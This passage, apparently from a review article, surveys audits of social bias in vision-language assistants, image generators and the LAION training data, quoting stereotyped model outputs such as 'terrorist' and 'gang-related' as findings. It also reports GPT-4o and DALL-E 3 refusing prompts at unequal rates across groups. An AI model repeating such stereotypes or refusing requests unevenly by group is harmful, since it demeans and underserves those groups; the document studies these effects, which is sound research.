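The negative scores in the gender-to-object column are harder to interpret, because the formula includes how often the object appears in captions. If a model mentions an object half as often as people do and the classifier is equally accurate, the score is (0.5 − 1) / (0.5 + 1), or −33 when multiplied by 100. The model would appear to have reduced bias even though its captions revealed gender as well as people's captions did. The test with covered people gives the object-to-gender scores better support.

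Burns and colleagues designed the Equalizer correction to make a model infer gender from the person's appearance. It reduced gender errors, but its LIC was the highest of the nine models at 11.8, compared with 7.2 for a version with the same extra training but no correction. Nair and colleagues' scores suggest that the objects in its captions also depended more on gender, though they compare Equalizer with a version of Show and Tell that lacked the extra training.

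### Changing only the person in the picture

Audits of visual assistants often use counterfactual images, which show the same scene with only the person's apparent race, gender or other characteristics changed. The auditor generates a set of these images, asks the assistant the same question about each, and compares the answers. This comes close to the strict test for a stereotyped association, although the image generator may also change the person's clothing or expression.

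In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) used 171,000 computer-generated pictures of people in various occupations. Each set of pictures varied two attributes together, such as race and gender, or gender and a physical characteristic like obesity. They collected over 57 million responses from five open assistants and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they tested on a smaller sample because of its cost. One prompt asked for five keywords describing the person's characteristics.

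The researchers used Perspective, an automated tool, to score each response for toxicity from 0 to 1. For each set of pictures, they subtracted the lowest score from the highest. On the keyword prompt, with race and gender varied, the difference averaged 0.20 for BakLLaVA, the highest among the open assistants, and 0.05 for GPT-4o. In the tenth of sets with the largest differences, it was at least 0.30 for BakLLaVA and 0.13 for GPT-4o.

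These differences alone are weak evidence of bias. Assistants choose words partly at random, so the highest and lowest scores in a set would differ somewhat even if race and gender had no effect. Better evidence is that pictures of the same groups repeatedly received the most toxic response. Among the sets with the largest differences, the picture with the most toxic response showed a Black person in 40–50% of cases when race and gender varied, and an obese person in 60–80% of cases when gender and physical characteristics varied. All five open assistants also produced the most toxic text for Black people in a test with real photographs.

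The obesity result needs some caution because Perspective may give a high score to a word like "fat" even when it only describes what the picture shows. But the assistants also described obese Latino people with words that no picture could support, including "lazy", "incompetent" and "selfish". For Black men, unusually common words included "rapper" and "jail" in responses from some of the open assistants and "gang-related" in GPT-4o's. One assistant gave "terrorist" as a keyword for a Middle Eastern person. Howard and colleagues stress that most responses were neutral and that the worst ones were rare.

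When the researchers asked for numerical ratings of job performance or suitability, they mostly found no meaningful differences between groups, except that obese people tended to receive lower ratings. An audit that used only ratings would have missed most of the racial stereotypes in the free text.

GPT-4o's lower toxicity scores may partly reflect refusals. The model declined to answer the keyword prompt for 4–6% of pictures of obese people, about five times the rate for other groups. A filter on toxic answers could explain the higher rate, but the service is still unequal.

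### Occupations in GenderBias-VL

*GenderBias-VL* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used counterfactual images to test links between gender and occupation. The researchers generated pictures of people at work and had an image-editing model change each person's gender. They then paired similar occupations, one with mostly male workers in the US and the other with mostly female workers, such as chief executive and executive secretary. An assistant had to choose which of the two a picture showed. The benchmark has 34,581 question pairs, 5,924 image pairs and 177 occupations. The researchers tested 15 open assistants, as well as GPT-4o and Google's Gemini-Pro.

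For each occupation, bias is the average change in the probability of the correct answer when the person is a man instead of a woman:

bias(job) = average of [P(job | man shown) − P(job | woman shown)]

The score for a pair of occupations is half the difference between the two:

pair bias = ½ × [bias(male-dominated job) − bias(female-dominated job)]

Suppose showing a man raises the probability of "chief executive" from 60% to 80% for pictures of chief executives, and lowers the probability of "secretary" from 90% to 70% for pictures of secretaries. The pair bias is then ½ × (20 + 20) = 20 percentage points.

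The researchers ran three versions of the test. In the first, they changed gender in both the picture and the question, which referred to "the female's" or "the male's" occupation. In the second, they changed gender only in the picture, and the question referred to "the person". In the third, they changed gender only in the question and replaced the person in the picture with a grey shape. The table shows the average size of the pair bias, in percentage points, for six of the open assistants. The figures for accuracy and for the effect of swapping the answer options come from the first version.

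| Assistant | Accuracy | Change in accuracy when options swap places | Bias, both changed | Bias, picture only | Bias, question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 77.6% | 8.8 | 6.48 | 5.77 | 4.75 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 67.7% | 59.8 | 3.29 | 3.36 | 2.37 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 59.7% | 73.0 | 2.72 | 1.58 | 2.05 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 59.1% | 81.1 | 2.91 | 2.55 | 1.65 |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | 55.7% | 86.2 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
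| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.2% | 95.7 | 1.85 | 1.60 | 1.25 |

The averages hide some much larger effects. For mPLUG-Owl2's most biased pair of occupations, the score was 34 points.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that more capable assistants tend to be more biased, but their figures suggest a less worrying explanation for part of this trend. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy changed by almost 96 points when the two options swapped places, so it was mostly choosing an option by its position. An assistant that does this will have a low bias score whatever associations it has learned. Assistants of similar ability can also differ in bias. The two most accurate assistants with comparable results, mPLUG-Owl2 and InstructBLIP, were both right about 77.5% of the time in the first version, but their average bias was 6.48 and 4.10, respectively.

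### Example images in the prompt

In-context learning means showing an assistant a few examples of a task before asking it to do the same with a new picture. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) studied six open assistants, varying the gender of the people in up to eight examples. The study measured bias as the error rate for men minus the error rate for women, so a negative number means a higher error rate for women.

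When the assistants captioned COCO photographs without being given any examples, the largest gap was 1.7 points, compared with about 30 for Show and Tell in 2018. Xiang and colleagues used only pictures of one person with a clear gender label, so the two tests are not identical, but the improvement is probably real.

The gaps were much larger when the assistants had to choose a pronoun. In one task, the researchers paired a picture of two people with text that began "The doctor and" and compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word. The gap was −45.4 points for MiniCPM-o 2.6 and +35.9 for Phi-3.5-vision, so one mostly failed on women and the other on men. It was only 3.6 points for Qwen3-VL, one of the newest of the six. Phi-3.5-vision had a gap of only 0.1 points in the captioning test on COCO, so an audit with a single task can be misleading.

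Examples of one gender usually made the assistants more likely to choose that gender. On a similar pronoun task with one person in the picture, MiniCPM's gap went from −27.5 to +27.2 after eight examples of women. In the task with two people, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of women after eight examples of men, but for only 9.7% after eight examples of women. The effects in captioning were far smaller. Phi-3.5-vision, which had the largest difference, used the wrong gender for 2.3% of women after examples of men and 0.8% after examples of women.

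The choice of examples had almost no effect on the gender gap when the assistants answered general questions about pictures. This suggests that the assistants were largely copying gendered words from the examples rather than forming stronger stereotypes about what men and women do. Biased captions are still a practical risk, because developers often select examples automatically by their similarity to the new picture. When Xiang and colleagues selected examples this way from a collection with twice as many men as women, Phi-3.5-vision's captions became at least as biased as with examples of men only. A standard measure of caption quality hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only quality would not notice the bias.

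### Questions that need no picture

The main objection to many of these benchmarks is that an assistant can answer some questions from the text alone. For example, a language model given no picture could favour "secretary" when asked whether "the female" is a chief executive or an executive secretary. That answer would reflect a stereotype, but it would not be evidence of a visual association.

Research on other subjects shows how strong this effect can be. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five assistants correctly identified and counted features in ordinary pictures of things like animals, logos and chess pieces. When the researchers altered the pictures, 75.7% of the assistants' answers matched what their prior knowledge would suggest.

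In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to fill in a missing word, first from the text alone and then with a picture. In one example, the text describes women playing something on a beach, which suggests volleyball, but the picture shows the women playing soccer and the men playing volleyball. When Google's Gemma 3 4B kept its wrong answer after receiving the picture, it still confirmed 92.9% of the time that the right answer, such as soccer, was present in the picture. However, it passed a test of rejecting the misleading alternative only 16.1% of the time, compared with 59.8% when it had corrected its answer after receiving the picture. A model can therefore recognise the visual evidence and still give the answer that the text suggests.

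GenderBias-VL allows a direct check on this problem. For mPLUG-Owl2, changing gender only in the question produced an average bias of 4.75 points, almost three quarters of the 6.48 points produced by changing both the question and the picture. The version that changes only the picture avoids the problem, as does Howard and colleagues' design, because the wording is the same for every picture in a set. An answer based on the text alone would therefore not differ between groups.

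This design has the opposite weakness, because an assistant that ignores the picture will appear unbiased. A low score is therefore weak evidence of low bias unless the assistant also answers accurately and its answers do not depend on the order of the options. Even a real difference does not show whether the stereotype lies in the image encoder or the language model. For example, the encoder might supply only the person's apparent gender, which the language model then links to an occupation.

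## What have audits of image generators found?

Most audits of image generators measure the mix of people in the pictures, not how the pictures portray them. The auditor writes prompts that mention no group, such as "a photo of a firefighter", and generates many images from each. Human annotators or a classifier label the perceived gender or race of each person, and the auditor compares each group's share with a baseline.

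Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, followed this procedure with four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators whose weights anyone can download. They wrote five neutral prompts for each of 20 occupations and generated 20 images per prompt with every version, for a total of 8,000. DeepFace, a face-analysis program, labelled each image "man" or "woman". One of the researchers checked 50 of the labels by hand and agreed with 48. Men appeared in 76.4% of the images. In the US workforce, women's share of these 20 occupations averages about half, so the choice of occupations does not explain the imbalance.

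### How the baseline changes the finding

Depending on the version, women appeared in 0–6% of the images of firefighters. Three baselines give three different verdicts on that figure:

| Baseline | Women among firefighters | Verdict on the images |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 44 to 50 points too few women |
| US workforce | 8% | 2 to 8 points too few women |
| Training data | Fewer than in generated images, in an earlier test | Too many women |

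The last row comes from *Fair Diffusion* (2023), which compared Stable Diffusion's images with LAION-5B, the collection of web images used to train it. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) points out that a training-data baseline is hard to set because captions often state a person's gender and neutral prompts do not. Comparing images with training data also measures how much a generator amplifies bias, not how biased its images are. Labour statistics are a flawed norm too, since a generator could match them perfectly by reproducing every existing imbalance.

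The auditor also has to match each prompt to a category in the statistics. Women are 48% of US scientists but 1–18% of the scientists in the images, which looks like a large gap by either of the first two baselines. But the official category includes both psychologists, about 75% of whom are women, and physicists, about 20% of whom are women. If "scientist" suggests a physicist, the gap could be as small as two points.

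The baseline even affects whether newer versions look fairer:

| Version | Men in images | Average distance from 50% | Women in images minus women in US workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | −27.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | −27.6 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | −31.2 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | −20.4 points |

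The newest of the four versions is almost seven points closer to the workforce than the oldest, but no closer to equal shares. Between SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the share of men fell from 65.5% to 45.2% in the ten occupations that Gupta and Brown class as historically female, but only from about 96.5% to 95% in the ten historically male ones. The increase in women was therefore almost entirely in jobs already associated with women.

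SDXL's poor result may partly reflect the settings, because Gupta and Brown generated all images at 512 × 512 pixels and SDXL's developers designed it for 1024 × 1024. *BiasIG* (2026), an audit of eight generators including SDXL, found that all but Stable Diffusion 1.5 were relatively balanced by sex but much less balanced by race. The two audits use different scores, so their disagreement is another reason not to quote a bias figure without describing how it was measured.

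### Two early audits

*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) tested Stable Diffusion with prompts of the form "A photo of the face of" followed by a description, generating 100 images from each. "A terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards, and "a thug" produced faces with dark skin. Prompts that contradicted a stereotype did not reliably remove it. Most images for "a white poor person" still showed darker skin, sometimes with blue eyes.

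For ten occupations, the researchers also compared the images with US labour statistics. They averaged CLIP's embeddings of photographs of people who identified as male or female, and as white, Black or Asian, then gave each generated image the label of the closest average. This method labelled 99% of the software developers as white, compared with 56% in the US workforce, and all the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants as female.

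These percentages are less certain than they look. CLIP, which was a component of Stable Diffusion, itself links occupations to groups, so a laptop or a uniform could have influenced the label. The method also offered only three races, so it had no suitable label for many people. However, the researchers' own inspection supports the general finding. They describe the developers in the images as almost exclusively pale and masculine-looking.

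The audit also covered pictures without people. The researchers compared images from prompts such as "a photo of a front door" with images from prompts that added "in North America", "in Asia" or "in Africa". When the prompt named no region, the image was closest to the North American ones for 99% of front doors and 96% of kitchens.

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, objected to assigning a gender or ethnicity to a generated face, because the person does not exist and so has no actual identity. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 to generate 2,040 portraits from 68 prompts that combined four gender phrases with 17 ethnicity phrases. A program then grouped the portraits into 24 clusters by visual similarity. One cluster contained mostly portraits from prompts that specified "man" or no gender, and "White", "Caucasian" or no ethnicity.

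The researchers next generated images for 146 professions and assigned each image to the most similar cluster. That one cluster received 40.1% of them. To compare the generators with the workforce, the researchers divided the professions into fifths by the share of women who work in them, and counted the images that fell into clusters where "woman" was a leading phrase:

| Professions, by share of women | US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
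|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

A separate test supports comparing these shares with workforce percentages, even though clusters are not genders. When a captioning model described the same images, 38.0%, 33.5% and 20.0% of its gendered captions for the three generators mentioned a woman. The column averages in the table are 38.6%, 33.6% and 17.6%, so the cluster method gives nearly the same overall result as gender labels without assigning a gender to any particular face.

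DALL-E 2 did worst in Luccioni and colleagues' audit, but Bianchi and colleagues had found that DALL-E's images of occupations showed a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features. Bianchi and colleagues attributed this to safeguards that OpenAI had added. Luccioni and colleagues could use DALL-E 2 only through OpenAI's servers, so they could not tell whether OpenAI was altering their prompts. Neither audit could therefore separate the image model's behaviour from that of the rest of OpenAI's system.

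### Letting a language model propose the biases

*OpenBias* (2024) is the strongest black-box answer to the charge that audits find only what they look for, because a language model, not the auditor, decides what to test. The method has three stages:

1. The language model reads ordinary captions and proposes attributes that a generator might depict one-sidedly. For "a chef in a kitchen", it could propose the chef's gender, with "man" and "woman" as possible values and a question to ask about each picture. A filter removes proposals that the caption already settles.
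2. The image generator produces several images from each caption.
3. A question-answering model looks at each image and answers the question. A program then calculates how unevenly the answers are spread.

The severity score is 1 minus the normalised entropy of the answers. Five men and five women give a score of 0, eight men and two women give 0.28, and ten men give 1. Like any entropy score, it measures departure from equal shares, even for attributes where nobody would want equal shares.

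OpenBias still relies on a list of biases, but a language model writes it. The list is based on captions, so it can miss biases that are obvious only in the pictures. *MineTheGap* (2025), which searches for prompts that bring out a generator's biases, ran OpenBias on 200 of them and got only 19 distinct kinds of bias. For a lioness in tall grass, OpenBias's proposals included the height of the grass and the colour of the animal. In *AutoDebias* (2025), OpenBias detected biases with 31.1% accuracy, compared with 91.6% for the paper's own method. That benchmark included details such as spiky hair and sleeve tattoos, which OpenBias was not designed to detect, so the gap is weak evidence of how well it detects gender or race bias.

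### Differences that counting misses

Counting the men and women in generated images reveals nothing when the prompt already specifies gender. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) instead tested how four generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, depict a man and a woman in the same job. These generators turn random noise into a picture step by step. Both images in each pair started from the same noise, and their prompts differed only in the word "man" or "woman", so the comparison meets the strict test for a stereotyped association. The study produced 50 such pairs for each of 20 occupations.

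The audit draws its concepts from the images and, like OpenBias, does not start from a fixed list of biases. Google's Gemini 2.5 described each picture under eight headings, such as activity, gaze and clothing, and was told not to infer gender. A program grouped the descriptions into a list of concepts, which the researchers finalized before comparing men with women. Gemini then answered a yes-or-no question about each concept for each image.

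All four generators more often showed men performing the task and women posing or idle. The differences in activity and head position were absent from portraits whose prompts named no occupation, so they come from combining gender with an occupation. Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator, by an average of 1.8 to 9.1 years depending on the generator. Gemini could still detect whether the person was a man or a woman, and might label the same stance "posing" more readily for a woman. The researchers partly guarded against this by adding measurements from separate programs that detect objects and body position.

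The most up-to-date broad audit, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026), examined attractiveness in 51,300 faces made by 27 generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. The prompts combined racial, ethnic or national categories with sex and occupation, and never mentioned looks. For every generator, the two main automated scorers, both trained on human ratings of attractiveness, gave higher average scores to faces from prompts for white people than to faces from prompts for Black or Nigerian people.

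A scorer trained on people's ratings may favour white faces, so the researchers also applied the scorers to photographs of real people. The gap in scores between white and Black faces was 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations in the photographs, but 0.61 and 0.74 in the generated images. Bias in the scorers therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The gap's exact size is less certain, because automated scores can diverge from human judgement. Between Midjourney v6 and v8, the difference in attractiveness between generated faces and photographs shrank according to the automated scores but grew according to human raters.

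### Stereotypes added before the image model runs

Many commercial generators first pass the user's prompt through a language model that expands or translates it. Users usually cannot turn this off, and the ordinary web interfaces do not show the revised prompt. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) audited this step in DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, all of which returned the revised prompts to developers.

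The researchers wrote 280 short English prompts about everyday subjects such as housing, work, politics and holidays. They submitted each one without a location, as a baseline, and in 31 versions that named a place and used a language associated with it, such as "a living room in Italy" written in Italian. This made 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

Some prompt revisions added national symbols unrelated to the request. For "an opposition politician in Australia", DALL-E 3's revised prompt included the Sydney Opera House and a koala. For a person doing sports in Egypt, it put the pyramids in the background. For a Finnish lawyer, GPT-Image-1.5 added a street of snow-dusted buildings.

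To measure how far each revision departed from the default, the researchers turned the revised prompts into embeddings and compared them:

markedness = 1 − cosine(revised prompt without a place, revised prompt with the place)

The US had the lowest average score in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the UK. Prompts in Finnish about Finland reached 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and Middle Eastern and North African places also scored high. A high score is not necessarily a fault, since a living room in Egypt should differ from one in Ohio. The ranking also mixes the effects of place and language, because the baseline prompts and those for the US and UK were all in English.

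A second score measures whether the revisions keep using the same few words for a place:

flattening = ½ × (prevalence + spread)

Prevalence is the share of the words added for a place that are distinctive to it. Spread is the share of prompts whose revision contains at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Switzerland and Finland scored highest, with words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appearing in 77–96% of their revised prompts, whatever the subject.

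The most distinctive words included "pyramid" and "sphinx" for Egypt, "desert" and "thobe" (a long robe) for Saudi Arabia, and "sombrero" and "mariachi" for Mexico. The abstract describes the flattened places as non-Western and non-Anglophone, but two rich European countries scored highest. One reason may be that snow and mountains fit into almost any scene, unlike a sphinx. The score measures repetition, and a less frequent stereotype can be more demeaning.

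Urman and colleagues then tested whether the revisions change the pictures. They took original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's revisions of them, and gave both to two image models with no revision step, Flux 2 Dev and a fast version of SDXL. They limited this test to English prompts about the US, the UK, Australia and India. A visual assistant described every image, and the researchers counted how often particular words appeared in its descriptions:

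| Place and word | Flux 2, original prompt | Flux 2, revised prompt | SDXL, original prompt | SDXL, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, "jack" (as in Union Jack) | 11.7% | 39.8% | 1.8% | 17.9% |
| UK, "decker" (as in double-decker) | 5.5% | 16.1% | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| Australia, "desert" | 0.0% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 9.6% |
| Australia, "arid" | 2.6% | 13.6% | 2.2% | 11.4% |

The same image model produced both sets of pictures, so the revised wording must have caused the increases. Revised prompts are also more detailed, but extra detail alone would be unlikely to produce double-decker buses. India was a partial exception because the image models already added items such as bindis and dhotis even with the original prompts, and revision did not clearly move SDXL's images further from the baseline.

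A smaller test on Switzerland separated the effect of prompt revision from that of prompt language. It compared images from prompts translated into German, French or Italian, English prompts with "in Switzerland" added, and revised versions of those English prompts. Revision alone changed the images substantially and added terms such as "lederhosen" and "fondue" to the prompts, so its effect is not limited to English-speaking countries.

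The experiment used substitute image models, so it cannot show what GPT-Image-1.5's own image model would draw from an unrevised prompt. The evidence for the commercial systems is only correlational. Depending on the system, an average of 33% to 46% of the words that most distinguished a place's images were also among the most distinctive words in its revised prompts. The other words could have come from the image model.

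Even so, part of the stereotyping arises before the image model runs. An internal audit of the image model would not find the source of the koala, because the model would only be drawing what the revised prompt described. The same problem can affect audits of race and gender. DALL-E 3 expanded the prompt "a family" into a description of an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children, so the language model had set the racial mix before the image was generated.

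Refusals can distort an audit too, because a refused prompt leaves no image to count. DALL-E 3 refused 72% of the political prompts about China and 50% of the Russian-language ones about Russia, but under 17% of those about English-speaking countries. Auditors also depend on companies to disclose the revised prompts. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's generator, but the company stopped returning these around March 2026.

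## How much of the bias comes from the training data?

A model can learn a stereotype already in its training data, or training can turn a weak pattern in the data into a strong one. To tell which, researchers need to know who appears in the training pictures and how the captions describe them. OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, so most of this research uses the public LAION datasets. Earlier researchers labelled only samples of these datasets or examined only the text.

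### Labelling 200 million people

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in the whole dataset, except for the roughly 9% of pictures no longer online. A detection program drew a box around each person. After the researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, about 200 million remained, in 108 million pictures. An annotator who checked 200 pictures found the boxes correct in 82.5% of them.

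People could not label so many boxes by hand, so the researchers trained classifiers in four steps:

1. Three visual assistants labelled a sample of 3 million boxes for perceived gender and 7 million for perceived race or ethnicity. To find enough people for each of seven race groups, the researchers searched the captions for related countries and terms.
2. The researchers kept boxes on which all three assistants agreed, with some exceptions for boxes that contained both men and women.
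3. They trained two versions of SigLIP on these boxes, one for gender and one for race, with 25,000 pictures per category.
4. The two classifiers labelled every box, with "unclear" as an option.

Two people then labelled 648 of the pictures independently. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. For race, kappa averaged 0.638 between the classifier and a person, and 0.654 between the two people. The classifier therefore agreed with a person almost as well as the two people agreed with each other, but perceived race is ambiguous for both the classifier and people. Disagreement was high among the White, Latino and Middle Eastern groups. For gender, the classifier never labelled someone "male" whom the annotators labelled "female", or the reverse.

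About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. White people made up 28%, about four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes had no clear race label.

### Crime words in the captions

The researchers next collected every picture whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words, and compared each group's share of these pictures with its share of the whole dataset. If a group makes up 4% of the dataset but 6% of these pictures, its change is +50%.

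| Perceived group | Change in share |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

People perceived as Middle Eastern appeared with crime words about three times as often as expected. The figure for men is more extreme than it looks, because men already make up about half of the pictures, so their share cannot increase by much more than 100%.

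The word list includes "arrest", "assault", "prosecution" and "battery", so some captions must refer to victims, lawyers or phone batteries. The counts measure how often a group appears alongside these words, not how often a caption calls someone a criminal. A model trained in the style of CLIP can learn the association whether or not the captions call anyone a criminal.

These figures fit the earlier finding that OpenCLIP, trained on a larger LAION dataset, strongly associated "terrorist" with Middle Eastern faces. They differ from the results for OpenAI's original CLIP, which was trained on different data and gave crime labels to white faces more often than to Black ones.

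### Comparing the data with the models

To test whether models reproduce the data's gender bias, Girrbach and colleagues needed a score for the data and a score for each model, for thousands of words. They used 2,261 social categories from a study of image search, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and 356 words from So-B-IT. Each word appeared at least 100 times in the captions. The comparison worked as follows:

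1. For the data, they found the captions containing the word, kept those whose pictures showed only men or only women, and calculated the share showing women.
2. For CLIP, they measured how much closer the word's embedding was to pictures of women than to pictures of men, in standard deviations.
3. For Stable Diffusion, they generated pictures from prompts such as "A picture of a sailor" until they had 100 that showed a single person of clear gender, or had made 500 attempts. The score was the share showing women.
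4. They plotted each word's data score against its model score and fitted a straight line.

R-squared measures how well the line fits:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors from the line) / (sum of squared distances from the average score)

R² is 0 if the line predicts no better than giving every word the average score, and 1 if every word lies exactly on the line. For the image-search categories, CLIP's R² was 0.71 when the test pictures came from LAION-400M itself, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other sets of pictures. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. The fit was weaker for So-B-IT's words, perhaps because many are adjectives that often describe things other than people.

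An R² of 0.64 means that the data score accounts for 64% of the variance in the model's score across words. The typical prediction error is still 60% as large as it would be from guessing the average each time, since √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6. The 64% is not the share of the model's bias that comes from the data, because R² would stay the same if a model shifted every word towards men by the same amount. Girrbach and colleagues saw signs of such a shift. Words that appeared equally often with men and women tended to lean male in CLIP, and many words that appeared mostly with women still produced mostly men in Stable Diffusion.

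The result is also only a correlation. Stable Diffusion learned from subsets of LAION-5B, a much larger related dataset, yet the fit was about as good as for CLIP models trained on LAION-400M itself. This may be because the two datasets are alike. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) analysed 79,902 faces from the larger dataset and found a similar surplus of men and White majority. But web pictures in general may follow the same patterns, in which case a good fit would be little evidence of this particular dataset's role.

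The study's most alarming result about the data is the one least clearly connected to the models. Almost all of the 59 crime words leaned male in both the data and CLIP, but a straight line fitted poorly, so the data did not predict well which words would lean most in CLIP. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with people who were not white. The study therefore does not show that the +206% for Middle Eastern people carries over into any model.

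Fitting curves instead of straight lines raised R² by only one to three points. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that indirect links explain more of the remaining variation. A word that rarely appears with people could still take on a gender association from other words that often appear beside it.

### Themes tied to each group

Counting chosen words has the same weakness as any fixed list, so the researchers also searched for themes. They had a visual assistant write a description of each of the 200 million people and turned the descriptions into embeddings. They then trained sparse autoencoders on these, auxiliary networks that rewrite each embedding as a combination of a few features out of thousands, many of them readable. They matched each feature to the closest of 2,392 topics and scored how strongly each topic was tied to each group:

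PMI(group, topic) = log [P(group and topic) / (P(group) × P(topic))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is 0 when the group and the topic are unrelated, and positive when they occur together more often than they would by chance.

The top themes included basketball and assault or injury for Black men, weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men, and markets and fruit for Southeast Asian women. The themes for white people were often generic, such as ageing, pregnancy and flowers. Girrbach and colleagues take this as a sign that white people are the default in the dataset.

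PMI picks out what is distinctive about a group, even if it is rare. Some matches are also plainly wrong. "Java (programming language)" scored high for Southeast Asian people because of the island, and "curling" for Black women, probably because of descriptions of hair. The assistant's own biases could also affect the themes. Crime words were rare in its descriptions, at 0.1% to 0.3%, but nearly three times as common for men as for women. The method is best used to suggest associations that can then be checked directly against the original captions.

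### When a model seems to exaggerate its data

Seshadri and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion amplifies the gender imbalance in its training pictures. For 62 occupations, they compared 500 training pictures whose captions mentioned the job with 500 generated pictures for each of four prompts:

amplification = |% women in generated pictures − 50| − |% women in training pictures − 50|

Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures for "engineer" but only 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 points. The average amplification over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

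Much of this came from the mismatch between captions and neutral prompts. People tend to mention gender in a caption when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. The fair comparison is therefore with captions that don't mention gender. Among those captions, only 10% of the engineers were women, the same as in the generated pictures. The gap shrank as the researchers matched the texts more closely:

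| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Most similar captions, without gender words | 4.35 |
| Captions without gender words, also used as the prompts | 2.05 |
| All captions, also used as the prompts | 0.68 |

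The last figure makes the model look less biased than it is, because many of those prompts specified a gender. The 2.05 is a better estimate of how much bias the model adds when the text leaves gender open. Even that may be too low, because the researchers excluded occupations whose majority gender differed between the training data and the generated images. Girrbach and colleagues saw the model depart most clearly from its data in those cases.

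The explanation doesn't change the results for someone who types "an engineer", since nine out of ten pictures still show men, but it does affect the choice of remedy. Adding more pictures of female engineers would help little if their captions all say "female engineer", because the model could keep linking the plain word "engineer" with men. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people use.

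### Larger datasets

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) compared 14 OpenCLIP models trained on either 400 million or two billion image-text pairs from LAION. The test pictures were unusually well controlled, showing 597 people with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts who had stated their own race and gender. Each model classified each picture as "human being" or one of the seven crime-related and non-human labels from OpenAI's original test.

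Birhane and colleagues found that when the dataset grew, the probability of the label "criminal" rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men in the larger models, but fell by 20% and 47% in the smaller ones. They treat larger datasets as a cause of worse stereotypes, but only the results from the larger models support that. They also warn that different labels or wording could reverse the results.

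The two datasets differ in filtering as well as size. The curators discarded pairs whose picture and caption had a CLIP cosine similarity below 0.3 for LAION-400M, but lowered the threshold to 0.28 for the larger dataset, which let in looser matches. An earlier paper by Birhane and others, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), compared the text of the two datasets and, according to the Mozilla Foundation, found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the larger one. The controlled experiment by Wang and colleagues, which increased the amount of data from a single source, found no consistent effect on gender bias, so the content of the added data probably matters more than its quantity.

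The comparison of 131 models by Ghate and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since dataset size had no significant effect on bias once they accounted for the choice of dataset. They used CC12M, a set of 12 million image-caption pairs, as the reference point because they expected it to produce the least bias. Models trained on most other datasets had higher bias scores. Yet Girrbach and colleagues found that CC12M has much the same mix of men, women and race groups as LAION-400M. One possible reason for the difference in bias is that CC12M's creators replaced people's names in the captions with "person". If so, the captions can matter as much as the number of people from each group. But the bias scores also covered subjects like flowers and insects, so models trained on this small dataset may simply have learned weaker associations of every kind.

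### Balancing the data

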